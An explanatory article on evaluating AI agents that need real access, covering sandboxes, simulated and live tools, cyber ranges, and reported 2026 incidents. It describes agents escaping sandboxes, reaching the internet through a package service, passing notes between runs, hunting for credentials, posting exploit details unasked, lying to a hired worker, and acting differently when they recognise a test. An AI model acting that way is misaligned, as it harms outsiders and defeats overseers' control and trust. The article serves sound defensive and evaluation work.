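# Testing AI systems that must be given real access to be tested

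## Why some tests of AI need real access

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, or of what it tends to do when left to choose. Many evaluations resemble written exams. The model answers a question in text, a person or program marks the answer, and nothing outside the test changes. Other evaluations test agents, which are AI models that work through many steps on their own using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Some of an agent's abilities show only when its tools work and reach other systems, so testing those abilities can affect people who have no part in the test. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a series of cases in which agents under test had acted against real websites, companies and people.

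A language model by itself only produces text. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, describe how a second program, called the scaffolding, turns that text into action. The scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes its next action, and the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the text the model sees at the next step. This repeats until the model returns an answer or gets stuck. A tool is anything the scaffolding can operate for the model, and a permission is a right attached to a tool. For example, an email account might have permission to write to anyone, or only to the tester's own address.

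Testers normally run the tools inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching anything outside it. OpenAI says its sandboxes restrict both the code a model can run and the effect its actions can have outside. Some sandboxes are more isolated than others. For some tasks, OpenAI turned off internet access, but it used to let models install software packages from a service hosted inside the company.

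### What a system can do and what it is placed to do

AI auditors use the term "affordances" for the things a system's tools, permissions and connections allow it to do. The usage goes back to 2023, when Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues made the term central to a scheme for deciding how much scrutiny an AI system needs, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. They defined available affordances as a system's "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world", and used them to distinguish several senses in which a system "can" do something.

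A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any possible set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. For a model that has learned to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. Reachable capabilities also include what the system could do after using its current affordances to obtain more. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator. Their more worrying example is a very capable system that can only talk to researchers through a terminal, and persuades them to connect it to the internet.

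Giving an AI system a new tool or connection doesn't change its absolute capabilities, but it does expand its contextual and reachable capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances. They also treat the distinction between training and deployment as a rough proxy for a change in affordances. Deployment is risky because it usually brings a sharp increase in affordances, but a system still in training can have dangerous ones too.

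### Access comes before the result

A tester might, for example, build four simulated computers for an imaginary freight company: a public website, a mail server, a shared file store and a payroll database. She hides a line of random characters in the payroll database. The agent starts on a fifth machine connected to the other four and is told to find the line and report it. This is a capture-the-flag task, the hidden line is the flag, and the simulated network is a cyber range. The four company computers are in scope, meaning the agent is allowed to attack them, and everything else is out of scope. Marking is easy because the tester only has to check whether the agent reported the right characters. Real ranges can be larger. OpenAI (2026) describes an exercise that AISI ran in July 2026, in which agents had to break into three connected simulated environments to reach the final flag.

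If the tester cuts her range off from the internet and the agent fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have needed the manual for the mail server or a free program that a human intruder would have downloaded in a minute. It scores zero in either case. Sharkey and colleagues point out that watching behaviour can prove that a system has an ability but can never conclusively prove that it lacks one. Kinniment and colleagues warn that their tests measured the particular agents they had built and set no upper limit on the risk from the underlying model, because somebody else might give the same model better tools.

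When an AI agent without internet access fails a test, it may have failed because it lacked the connection rather than the ability. Testers can rule out that explanation by giving the agent access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute did this so that its agents could download tools and work under the conditions that a capable human attacker would have. But an agent that can download a program can usually send data out as well. This access expands what the agent can do, as release would. If release is risky because of the access it gives an agent, the test is already partly a deployment. A developer is supposed to hold back a release until an evaluation shows that the system is safe, but that evaluation has to grant some of the same access first.

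In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues compared tests for dangerous abilities to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a microbe new properties to study them. They proposed risk assessments and official certification before the riskier tests, but only for models considerably larger than those that existed then.

One objection is that a test is a very small deployment, in which the developer keeps control of the model and staff can watch it and shut it down. These safeguards help a good deal when someone is actually watching. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its security alert, but the agents' out-of-scope activity had begun three days earlier. A better objection is that access can grow in stages, from simulated tools to live ones, with each result informing the next step. Staging helps as long as the testers keep reassessing the risk. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet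 access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

### Testing without safeguards

Released models come with safeguards: instructions, training to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers, which are filters that block prohibited activity in a model's inputs and outputs. Testers often switch some of these off. If a filter blocks the agent on the freight company's network, the tester learns more about the filter than about the agent. Safeguards can also fail in use, because people find phrasings that get around a refusal and a thief who copies a model can retrain it.

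When a model refused a task, Kinniment and colleagues replaced the refusal by hand with a sentence saying that the model would make a plan for the task, and let it continue from there. In one run, which tested whether the model could obtain a person's password with a fraudulent email, it refused ten times, at about 6% of its actions. The researchers wanted to measure the agent's ability, and its refusals interfered with that. With current models, the developer supplies a version with reduced filters or lets a trusted tester disable them, so an outside evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outside evaluators often get too little access to the model, too little information and too little time, and that their results can be less rigorous as a result.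 The paper concerns the tester's access to the model rather than the model's access to the world, but a demand for rigour increases the need for both.

The risk is fairly contained when testers only lower a model's safeguards or only give it live access. A model without filters in a sealed sandbox can devise an attack but can only aim it at simulated machines. A model with its filters on and access to a browser is close to what the public already uses. A model with both lowered safeguards and live access can attack a real target with no filter to stop it. AISI noted that the public cannot get models with this combination.

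In all the 2026 cases, the models had real access, whether or not the testers had meant to provide it, and ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had deliberately reduced them in its July test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic confirms in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the same was true of its models, both in the tests it disclosed on 30 July and in AISI's tests. Anthropic later checked three of its incidents against the cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5, a generally available model, and found that the classifiers would have blocked all three, so the filters that testers remove to get a cleaner measurement would also have protected outsiders in those cases.

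### The hired worker in the GPT-4 test

An early attempt to give a model some real access under supervision involved GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI gave early versions to ARC Evals, a group since renamed METR, to find out whether the model could copy itself to new machines and acquire money and computing power on its own. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's safety document for the model, made one episode well known. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. When the worker asked, laughing, whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment.

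ARC Evals' fuller account, *The TaskRabbit example*, makes the model look much less independent. The model had no browser, so it wrote commands to click or type, and a researcher carried them out on the real website and described the resulting page in text. The prompt had supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a debit card with $250 on it, and a plan to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. When the model met another puzzle and proposed handing it to a copy of itself, the researcher deleted that and added a hint that the worker could solve it. The model did come up with the lie itself, just after writing that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

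Everything that reached the outside in this run passed through a person who could have stopped it. Even so, a real worker did the job for real money and received a false answer to a direct question. The arrangement also damaged the measurement. The last puzzle expired before the agent could submit the solution, plausibly because the relay was slow, and the researcher ended the run there to avoid pressing the worker further.

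ARC Evals later tightened the method. In the experiments that Kinniment and colleagues reported, overseers no longer helped an agent that was stuck, and they checked actions with real-world effects before allowing them. ARC Evals' rule was to carry out a step if it was safe and legal, and to simulate its result if it could do harm. For the password test, which targeted a real student who had consented, overseers diverted the agent's emails to themselves and played the student's part. A person can do this for 48 runs of a 2023 agent, but it would be harder for the runs behind Anthropic's 2026 incidents, which each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

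OpenAI reported that ARC had found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself, but called the finding preliminary. ARC had not been able to train the model further for the task, and it had tested earlier versions. The version OpenAI released was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, which managed only the easiest of twelve tasks, but said their evaluations could not rule out the dangerous ability in near-future agents.

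### How a test reaches outsiders

In 2026 the agents reached outsiders by three routes, without a researcher passing on their messages. One was a sandbox escape, in which the system exploits a flaw in its isolation to get out. According to Anthropic's summary of the test that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated environment, then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

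Sometimes operators believe a test environment is isolated, but a misconfiguration has left a connection open, and the agent uses it. Anthropic found four such incidents in its own records. In all four, the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. OpenAI reported a similar case at Irregular, a security firm that tests OpenAI's models.

The remaining way for agents to get real access is for testers to give it to them on purpose, as AISI did. Its agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI said explicitly that this was not an escape, and that none of its agents had tried to break out of the sandbox into the institute's other systems.

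These cases call for different fixes. An escape is evidence that a model can defeat a barrier, so the barrier needs strengthening. A misconfiguration is not evidence of that skill, because there was no barrier to defeat. The testers needed to check before the run that the sandbox was closed. Where the testers opened the connection themselves, a stronger sandbox would have changed little. They needed to limit where the connection led and have a monitor that could stop the run. How an agent got access also affects how to judge its conduct. Anthropic's models had been misinformed about where they were. AISI's agents were given internet access as part of the exercise, and the simulated networks were named as their targets, but their instructions did not spell out what they could and could not do with the connection.

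## Choosing between simulated, copied and live tools

Testers have several options between a sealed sandbox and the open internet. They are easier to compare on a single task, such as having an agent open an account with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers over the internet, and use it to rent a server. An agent that could do this unaided could run copies of itself on a machine its developer does not control.

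| Degree of access | How the server task works | Main cost | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool replies written by another model | A second model plays the provider and writes what the agent sees | Model use for every reply | Nobody outside the test |
| Self-hosted copies | The agent signs up with an imitation provider on the tester's own machines | Building and maintaining the copy | Nobody outside, while the isolation holds |
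| Recorded or filtered web | The agent reads saved pages, or fills in the real form while a filter stops the last step | Preparing a recording or filter for each task | With a filter, the website's operator, if the wrong request gets through |
| Open internet | The agent can reach any provider, but has no phone number or bank card | Constant monitoring, and results that are hard to repeat | Anyone whose system the agent can reach |
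| Real accounts or money | The agent has a working phone number and card, and the rental is real | Fees, and staff to approve each step | The provider, and anyone the agent pays or deceives |

### Tool replies written by another model

A simulated tool takes the least work to set up because it needs no real provider. When the agent sends a request to open an account, a second language model writes a plausible reply based on a description of the tool. ToolEmu, a system from 2023, used GPT-4 this way to look for risky behaviour without anyone having to build the tools. *SynthTools* (2025) describes a newer version in which the simulating model also receives notes on the current state of the task, so that it can return an error for a faulty request and a fitting answer for a correct one. Another model then checks thousands of the replies.

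A simulated tool is enough to show how an agent plans, including whether it picks a suitable machine and whether it enters a false name on the form. But a model generates the provider's responses, and they may differ from a real provider's. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of such simulators, mentions cases in which the simulator made up a rule and blocked an action that the real system would have accepted. In the server task, the simulator might require new customers to give a company registration number, and the agent would fail because of a requirement that the real provider doesn't have.

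Long tasks are harder to simulate because the simulated replies have to stay consistent. If a task involves creating an account and then a server, the account has to exist before the server does, and the server's address has to stay the same in every later reply. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models predicted a program's behavior less accurately as the number of linked changes grew. Training a model to imitate tools does not remove the underlying problem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) was trained this way and, according to its scoring instructions, has no access to the real system's state.

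Recordings of real tools help developers build and check simulators. The simulator in *ParaAgent* (2026), built for training agents, draws on 241,949 recorded requests and replies. It rejects malformed requests by fixed rules, reuses stored replies and has a model write the rest. *MCP-Persona* (2026) describes simulators made of ordinary program code and compares them with 14 real tools from the office app Lark on 50 recorded interactions. Half of those interactions were failures, which are a useful check because an agent often needs a specific error message to work out what to fix. A simulator based only on the tools' documentation returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific ones.

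### Copies of websites and networks

A copy is a working program, so it keeps track of its own state. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used open-source software to build an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and filled them with data from real sites. It avoided live websites because CAPTCHAs and changing content would have made comparisons between agents unfair. A script can reset the copies to the same starting point, and a program can check the outcome, for example by looking for the order in the shop's database. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks, while people managed 78.24%.

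Agents have since become much better at those tasks. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reused the four sites for 532 new, more tedious tasks, which took over 300 hours to develop. It also notes that about 20% of the original WebArena tasks had ambiguous instructions or annotation errors, which matter more as scores rise. New sites take more work to build than new tasks. *WebForge* (2026) estimates that one simulated software company, with 175 tasks, took about 3,000 person-hours. *WebForge* instead uses AI agents to generate whole websites and add the pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays that tidier copies leave out.

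An imitation cloud provider could let the agent complete the whole sign-up, using an imitation inbox and phone, and then start a real machine inside the tester's own network. Testers could not be confident that it reproduced a real provider's fraud checks, because providers have good reason to keep those secret.

Cyber ranges provide stand-ins for real networks, as WebArena does for websites. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) of AISI explained the institute's move towards them. He described capture-the-flag tasks as mostly Linux servers on a flat network, where every machine can see every other. They rarely include convincing false leads or defensive monitoring. AISI therefore began running virtual machines on its own servers, which let it use several operating systems and control how the machines connect. Ghanem suggested that good ranges are scarce partly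 because the people able to build them are busy defending real networks.

One of the resulting ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, so testers can see how far a failed run got. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version managed 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

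AISI's ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and an agent was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The agent also started with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

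AISI's next ranges were harder. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The test still made the models look somewhat more capable than they were. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

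A tester who owns a real system can copy it, including its defences. In July 2026 AISI had several models attack a staging copy (a duplicate for trying out changes) of its own platform. One model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Finding it cost under £150 in model use.

### Recorded and filtered web access

Recordings of real pages let an agent see real websites without contacting them. The tester compares each of the agent's actions with what a person did on the same page. *WebPageBench* (2026) points out that this method is easy to repeat but scores the path rather than the outcome. If the agent tries a link that nobody followed during the recording, there is no page to show it.

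A filter on live access avoids this problem. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks, such as making bookings and applying for jobs, across 144 live websites. A person first completed each task and identified the request that would place the order or submit the form. During the agent's run, the system captured and blocked that request but let other traffic through, so the testers could see exactly what the agent would have sent. When people repeated the tasks as a check, the filter blocked the right request every time and never interfered with ordinary browsing.

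The protection covers only the requests that the testers marked in advance. Zhang and colleagues call it a "task-scoped safety envelope" and do not claim that other browsing is harmless. They excluded tasks that require phone codes or government ID, and tasks that make several irreversible changes. Renting a server would probably fall outside these limits because the agent must first open an account. Blocking the sign-up would prevent the rental, and allowing it would give the agent a real account.

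Agents did much worse on ClawBench's live sites than on copies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models, completed 33.3% of the tasks, at an average cost of $7.51 each, but had scored far higher on established tests with self-hosted sites. Those tests used different tasks, so the gap does not isolate the effect of using real websites.

The scores are even harder to interpret because agents fail for different reasons. On ClawBench, anti-bot systems stopped some agents, while others refused harmless requests or reached the last button and did not press it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that failures on live sites reflect both the agent's limits and the site's restrictions. Live tests also go out of date. According to *WebForge*, nearly half the tasks in Mind2Web, a benchmark drawn from real websites, expired within two years.

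### The open internet and real money

With an unfiltered internet connection, an agent can read the provider's current instructions, download software and try any route it finds. But it can also reach strangers' systems, as it could in AISI's July 2026 test, and the tester can't reset the internet after a run. An open connection is a particularly awkward choice for the server task if the agent has no phone number or card. It can't sign up honestly without them, so the routes most likely to work involve using someone else's account or persuading a person to help. The test would show whether the agent can get around its lack of an identity, but it would put strangers at risk.

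A tester can remove that pressure by giving the agent a phone number and a card with a low limit. Only this arrangement can show that a real provider accepts the agent as a customer. ARC Evals came close to this arrangement in its GPT-4 test.

If an agent succeeds once with real money, that is strong evidence that it can do the task. A single failure is weak evidence that it can't, because the provider's fraud filter might have blocked the attempt over the card or the time of day. Repeating the attempt would require more accounts and phone numbers, and could itself look like fraud. Success also leaves the agent with a computer outside its developer's network, which is the situation the test was meant to study. The tester should therefore keep control of the account and be able to close it without the agent's cooperation.

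### Splitting a dangerous ability into parts

Much of the question can be answered without any of this. In 2025 AISI's *RepliBench* introduced a set of tests for autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself across the internet. AISI worked backwards from that outcome to four things an agent would have to do:

- obtain its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
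- install itself on new computers
- acquire money or computing power
- keep its access to those computers and avoid coming back under human control

The institute broke these down further until each part was small enough to test, which produced 20 evaluations. Its announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in a figure. All of them ran in a sandbox, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible.

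The server task is split into separate tests here. In one, the agent signs up for Amazon's cloud service, with simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it must pass a simple identity check using a generated selfie and a matching photo of a made-up ID card. The seven models tested were good at navigating providers' websites and choosing machines of the right size, but all failed the identity check. AISI expected models to do better on that check as image generation improved.

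The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time meets this threshold. The measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, but is less informative when a provider closes an account after the first suspicious request.

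A model that cannot do all the parts probably cannot replicate itself, so AISI treats failure as support for a claim that the model is safe in this respect. Passing every part does not show that a model can do the whole task. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each of four independent stages would get through all four only 41% of the time, and a simulated provider may omit an obstacle that would have stopped it. The inference from failure to safety also depends on the breakdown being complete, since an agent might find a route that AISI did not think of. The method is most useful while models still fail some part. Once a model passes every part, testers need a more realistic test of the whole task, which AISI named as a next step.

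### Models that recognise a test

In RepliBench, some models noticed they were in a simulated environment and then refused to finish the task. The tester records this as a failure, although the model might have continued with a real provider.

Models can often tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a practical need. They mainly measured how likely a model was to rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect recognition. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unasked,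 provided that the models answer honestly.

Models mention that they might be in a test much less often when they aren't asked. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test that includes controlling simulated robots, found signs of suspicion in the visible reasoning of 19% of hazardous episodes when the model gave a single response, and 6% when it controlled the robot step by step. Most of these came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate in its tasks but treats it as a minimum, because a model can be aware of a test without writing that it is.

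Researchers with access to a model's internal activity find more signs that it recognises tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites such signs in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude. Recent models also seem to act on this recognition more often. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company does not say how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

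Two results suggest that tests make models look safer than they are, although the direction of this bias is not obvious. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls tentative, where Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% after an added line told it that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour.

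The OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results when the stated purpose was right and worsened them when it was wrong. A model that mistakes an artificial obstacle for part of the puzzle may proceed despite a warning that it would obey in real use.

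### What live access adds

Artificial tests can overstate or understate what a model can do, which is a strong argument for realistic ones. A network without defenders makes an attack look easier than it is, while an invented error message can make a simple errand look impossible. Testers cannot correct for this with a safety margin because they don't know whether the result is too high or too low. If a test underestimates a dangerous ability, a developer could release a model that harms far more people than a supervised live test would have.

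But testers can get most of that realism without using a stranger's computer. AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions, and its staging copy had real defences from the start. Live access also does not reliably stop a model from recognising a test. BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard research questions, uses the real web, yet Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. In *SayDo*, by contrast, models rarely remarked that the robot's surroundings were simulated, although the camera images did not look like photographs. Models may recognise a test more from the task's wording and purpose than from how realistic its surroundings look.

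Live access is hardest to replace when the result depends on how a particular outside service responds, as it does with the provider's identity and fraud checks in the server task. A tester could ask the provider to run those checks on a test account that cannot rent anything, and keep the inbox, the payment and the server inside the copy. The agent would then face the real checks, which nobody else can imitate well, and the provider would know about the test in advance.

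## What a sandbox isolates and where it fails

A copied website or network protects outsiders only while it stays isolated. Several barriers isolate it, and each depends on something outside itself. On the freight company range, for example, the agent's machine and the four company computers might run on one physical server. That server belongs to a larger network, and the agent may need a service on that network to install software. Another program has to start the run, operate the scaffolding and record the results. A flaw or a wrong setting in any of these can let the agent out.

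### Containers and virtual machines

The innermost barrier is usually a container, which gives a program its own files and hides most of the rest of the computer. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard Containerisation* describes containers as isolated spaces on a shared host, the computer that runs them all. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A container normally stops an agent from reading the host's files or interfering with another run. It fails if the agent can exploit a flaw in the kernel, or if the operator has given the container too many rights over the host.

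A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, with its own operating system and kernel. To escape, an agent that takes over this kernel would normally still have to exploit the hypervisor, the program that divides the real hardware among virtual machines. According to MITRE's *MID-015*, an entry in a security guide for device designers, a kernel usually gives an attacker more to target than a hypervisor does. Engineers therefore tend to regard containers as weaker isolation, although containers slow a computer down less.

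In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) set 18 tasks in which a container with a planted weakness ran inside a virtual machine. Claude Opus 4.5 escaped the container in about half of its attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. The paper cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a hypervisor as the bare minimum, and to run containers inside it to remove privileges the agent doesn't need.

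### The host and the program that runs the test

Testers often share a folder between the host and the sandbox to supply files or collect results. If the agent can write to that folder, it may be able to change the settings for later runs and give them more rights than the tester intended. Inspect, UK AISI's open-source program for running evaluations, blocks writable shared folders for this reason. *Sandboxing*, UK AISI's manual for this part of Inspect, explains that this protection covers only the folders. Other privileges a tester grants to a container can still expose the host to the agent.

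Inspect also checks that the container software is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs. It doesn't check for the latest security updates, which remain the operator's responsibility. AISI advises against relying on an ordinary user account to confine a hostile model, because a capable one may gain full control of its container.

In 2024, a misconfigured service gave OpenAI's o1 model another way to reach its target during a capture-the-flag task. According to Marchand and colleagues, the model found the service, which managed containers, on the machine that hosted the test and used it to read protected files. This did not require a flaw in the container, because the service controlled containers from outside.

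Some agents need to start containers as part of their work. University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* describes a way to allow this without exposing the host's container service. The agent works in a small virtual machine with its own container service and can't see or control the host's containers. It can still read the project folder that the user started it from, including anything confidential there.

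The program that runs the test should stay outside the sandbox. Inspect sends the model's commands into the sandbox and collects the results, which keeps the agent away from the scoring and from the controls that start and stop runs. This separation depends on the program safely handling whatever the sandbox returns. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, UK AISI's 2025 announcement of the tools, said that agents might in future try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox, and that UK AISI was considering defences.

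### The network boundary

Network rules determine which addresses the agent's machine can contact. If a tester writes no network configuration, Inspect generates one that disables network access. If she writes her own, it replaces the generated one entirely, and the container software usually allows outgoing internet traffic by default. The freight company range needs its own configuration because its five machines have to reach each other. If the tester leaves out the restriction, she unintentionally gives all five internet access. She can prevent this by using an internal network, which connects the machines only to each other.

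Even a correct setting covers only the programs inside the container. In Inspect, a tool's code runs in the main evaluation program, and only the work it passes to the sandbox runs inside the container. An agent can therefore still get information from the internet through a web search tool when the container has no network connection. The same may be true of a tool the tester wrote, if its code contacts the internet directly.

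### Indirect access

The agent may also reach the internet through a service that the tester lets it use. Suppose the freight company agent needs free software. The tester can block the agent's direct internet access but let it connect to a package service inside her organisation, which downloads programs from public sites and passes them on. If the agent can make that service fetch something other than a package, it has indirect access to the internet, even if all the rules on its own machine work.

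OpenAI's internal package service worked this way, and the company kept its network controls separate from the containers. According to OpenAI, one agent in the July test took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and, when the network controls blocked its outgoing traffic, reached the internet by exploiting the package service.

A sandbox has no internet access only if none of the services the agent can reach gives it a path to an outside address. The tester has to check what each service can contact and whether the agent can influence that, then repeat the check for every system along the chain. A long list of blocked websites is poor evidence of isolation, since a single overlooked service can give the agent a way out.

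Testers can shorten the chain by installing everything before the run. Inspect has a setting for machines that cannot download anything. It checks that all the required software is already there and stops before the test begins if something is missing. When everything is preinstalled, the agent can use only the programs the tester thought of. An internal store of approved packages allows more choice, provided it holds copies and can't fetch new packages at the agent's request.

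A service can also connect runs that the tester meant to keep apart. OpenAI's agents used the package service to leave notes for each other. The shared login that OpenAI had given them to install software was enough to leave the early notes, so they didn't need to exploit a vulnerability.

### The model's own interface

Most agents need a connection to the model. Inspect usually keeps this connection outside the sandbox, along with the evaluation program. But some agents are complete programs that run inside the sandbox. They have to call the model from there, usually through a proxy, which passes their requests on.

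UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why it had been deployed. At first, the agent could reach nothing outside the sandbox except proxies for language models. It identified AISI by name, worked out a staff member's full name from a username in the network settings, and recognised the cloud provider. A single request to the model service returned more than a thousand names of models that AISI had fine-tuned, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research.

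The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. When they added a proxy layer to hide AISI's addresses, the agent went around it and identified the institute from outside services. The agent had instructions to look for this information, so the result is little evidence of how often agents would do so unprompted. But it shows that a connection can be limited to its intended purpose and still reveal who is running the test. Testers who want the model to behave as it would in ordinary use have a reason to limit what the agent can learn about them. Removing every detail may not help, though, because AISI points out that an empty environment can itself look like a test.

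### Credentials

Passwords, keys and login tokens can make the other barriers irrelevant. A closed network does not protect a permitted service from an agent that holds an administrator's password for it. Anthropic asks outside testers to keep the model's API key outside the sandbox. AISI gave OpenClaw dummy keys. The University of Cambridge's setup keeps the user's login token on the host, outside the sandbox.

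Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview lacked a login for a work tool, it sometimes searched for one among the resources it could reach. When its sandbox was too restrictive for the task, it sometimes tried to start a job with looser permissions. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses in internal use, and Anthropic described these attempts as unsubtle and often ineffective. But even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 such responses in every million, and one working login may be enough to get around a restriction.

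A single mistake does more damage when workloads share credentials. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same login for the package service, and agents found a way to use it to gain administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads in early July. Giving each run its own login, with only the rights that run needs, would limit what an agent could do with the login and make it possible to tell which run had used it.

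### AISI's guidance on matching isolation to the test

Not every test needs every barrier at its strongest. AISI's sandboxing guidance describes isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from damaging or taking over the computer that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls the agent's contact with other systems.

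The axes help because a tester can set each one separately. An agent that looks up facts on the public web needs a network connection but may not need to run any code. On the freight company range, the agent should be free to run any code, so the host needs strong protection and the network should reach only the five machines.

The toolkit AISI released with this guidance offered three kinds of sandbox. Docker Compose runs a small group of containers and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes manages larger sets of containers and starts or stops them as needed. For high-risk tests, AISI recommends Proxmox, which provides virtual machines. Inspect's current manual lists eight options, including one called "local", which runs commands on the tester's computer with no sandbox. AISI leaves the choice for each test to the senior person responsible and the technical lead.

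In 2025 UK AISI described accidental damage to infrastructure as its main concern. Host isolation protects against that, but in AISI's July 2026 test the open network exposed outsiders. Readers can't tell whether outsiders were safe from the word "sandboxed" alone. They also need to know how each axis was set.

### The Mythos Preview escape

AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos Preview Reportedly Posted Sandbox Exploit Details to Public Websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic instructed an earlier version of Mythos Preview to get past the network restrictions of a secured sandbox and contact a researcher, and that the model did so. The researcher found out from an unexpected email, according to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's safety document for the model.

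The assignment included the escape and the email. Futurism reports that the model also posted about its exploit on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. A test that asks a model to break out and send one message relies on the model to stop there, because the sandbox has already failed and can't stop it.

Anthropic did not consider this a full escape from containment. The sandbox was on a different computer from the system that ran the model and held its weights, and the model did not show that it could reach those weights or any of the company's internal systems. This separation protected Anthropic's most valuable assets, but it did not protect outsiders, because the agent needed only an internet connection to send an email or post on a website.

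### The rebuilt environments

After the July incident, OpenAI began to rebuild its research environments on the assumption that any one part might fail. It now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Each sandbox has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox itself and one in the cluster of computers it belongs to. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary or opening a new route out.

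The sandbox in the July test already ran inside a virtual machine, so the independent network layers may be the more important change. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach. High-risk workloads may have neither direct nor indirect internet access, although some can use a cache of web content. The same cache can fetch live pages for other research workloads with OpenAI's approval, so the restriction on high-risk tests depends partly on keeping those uses separate.

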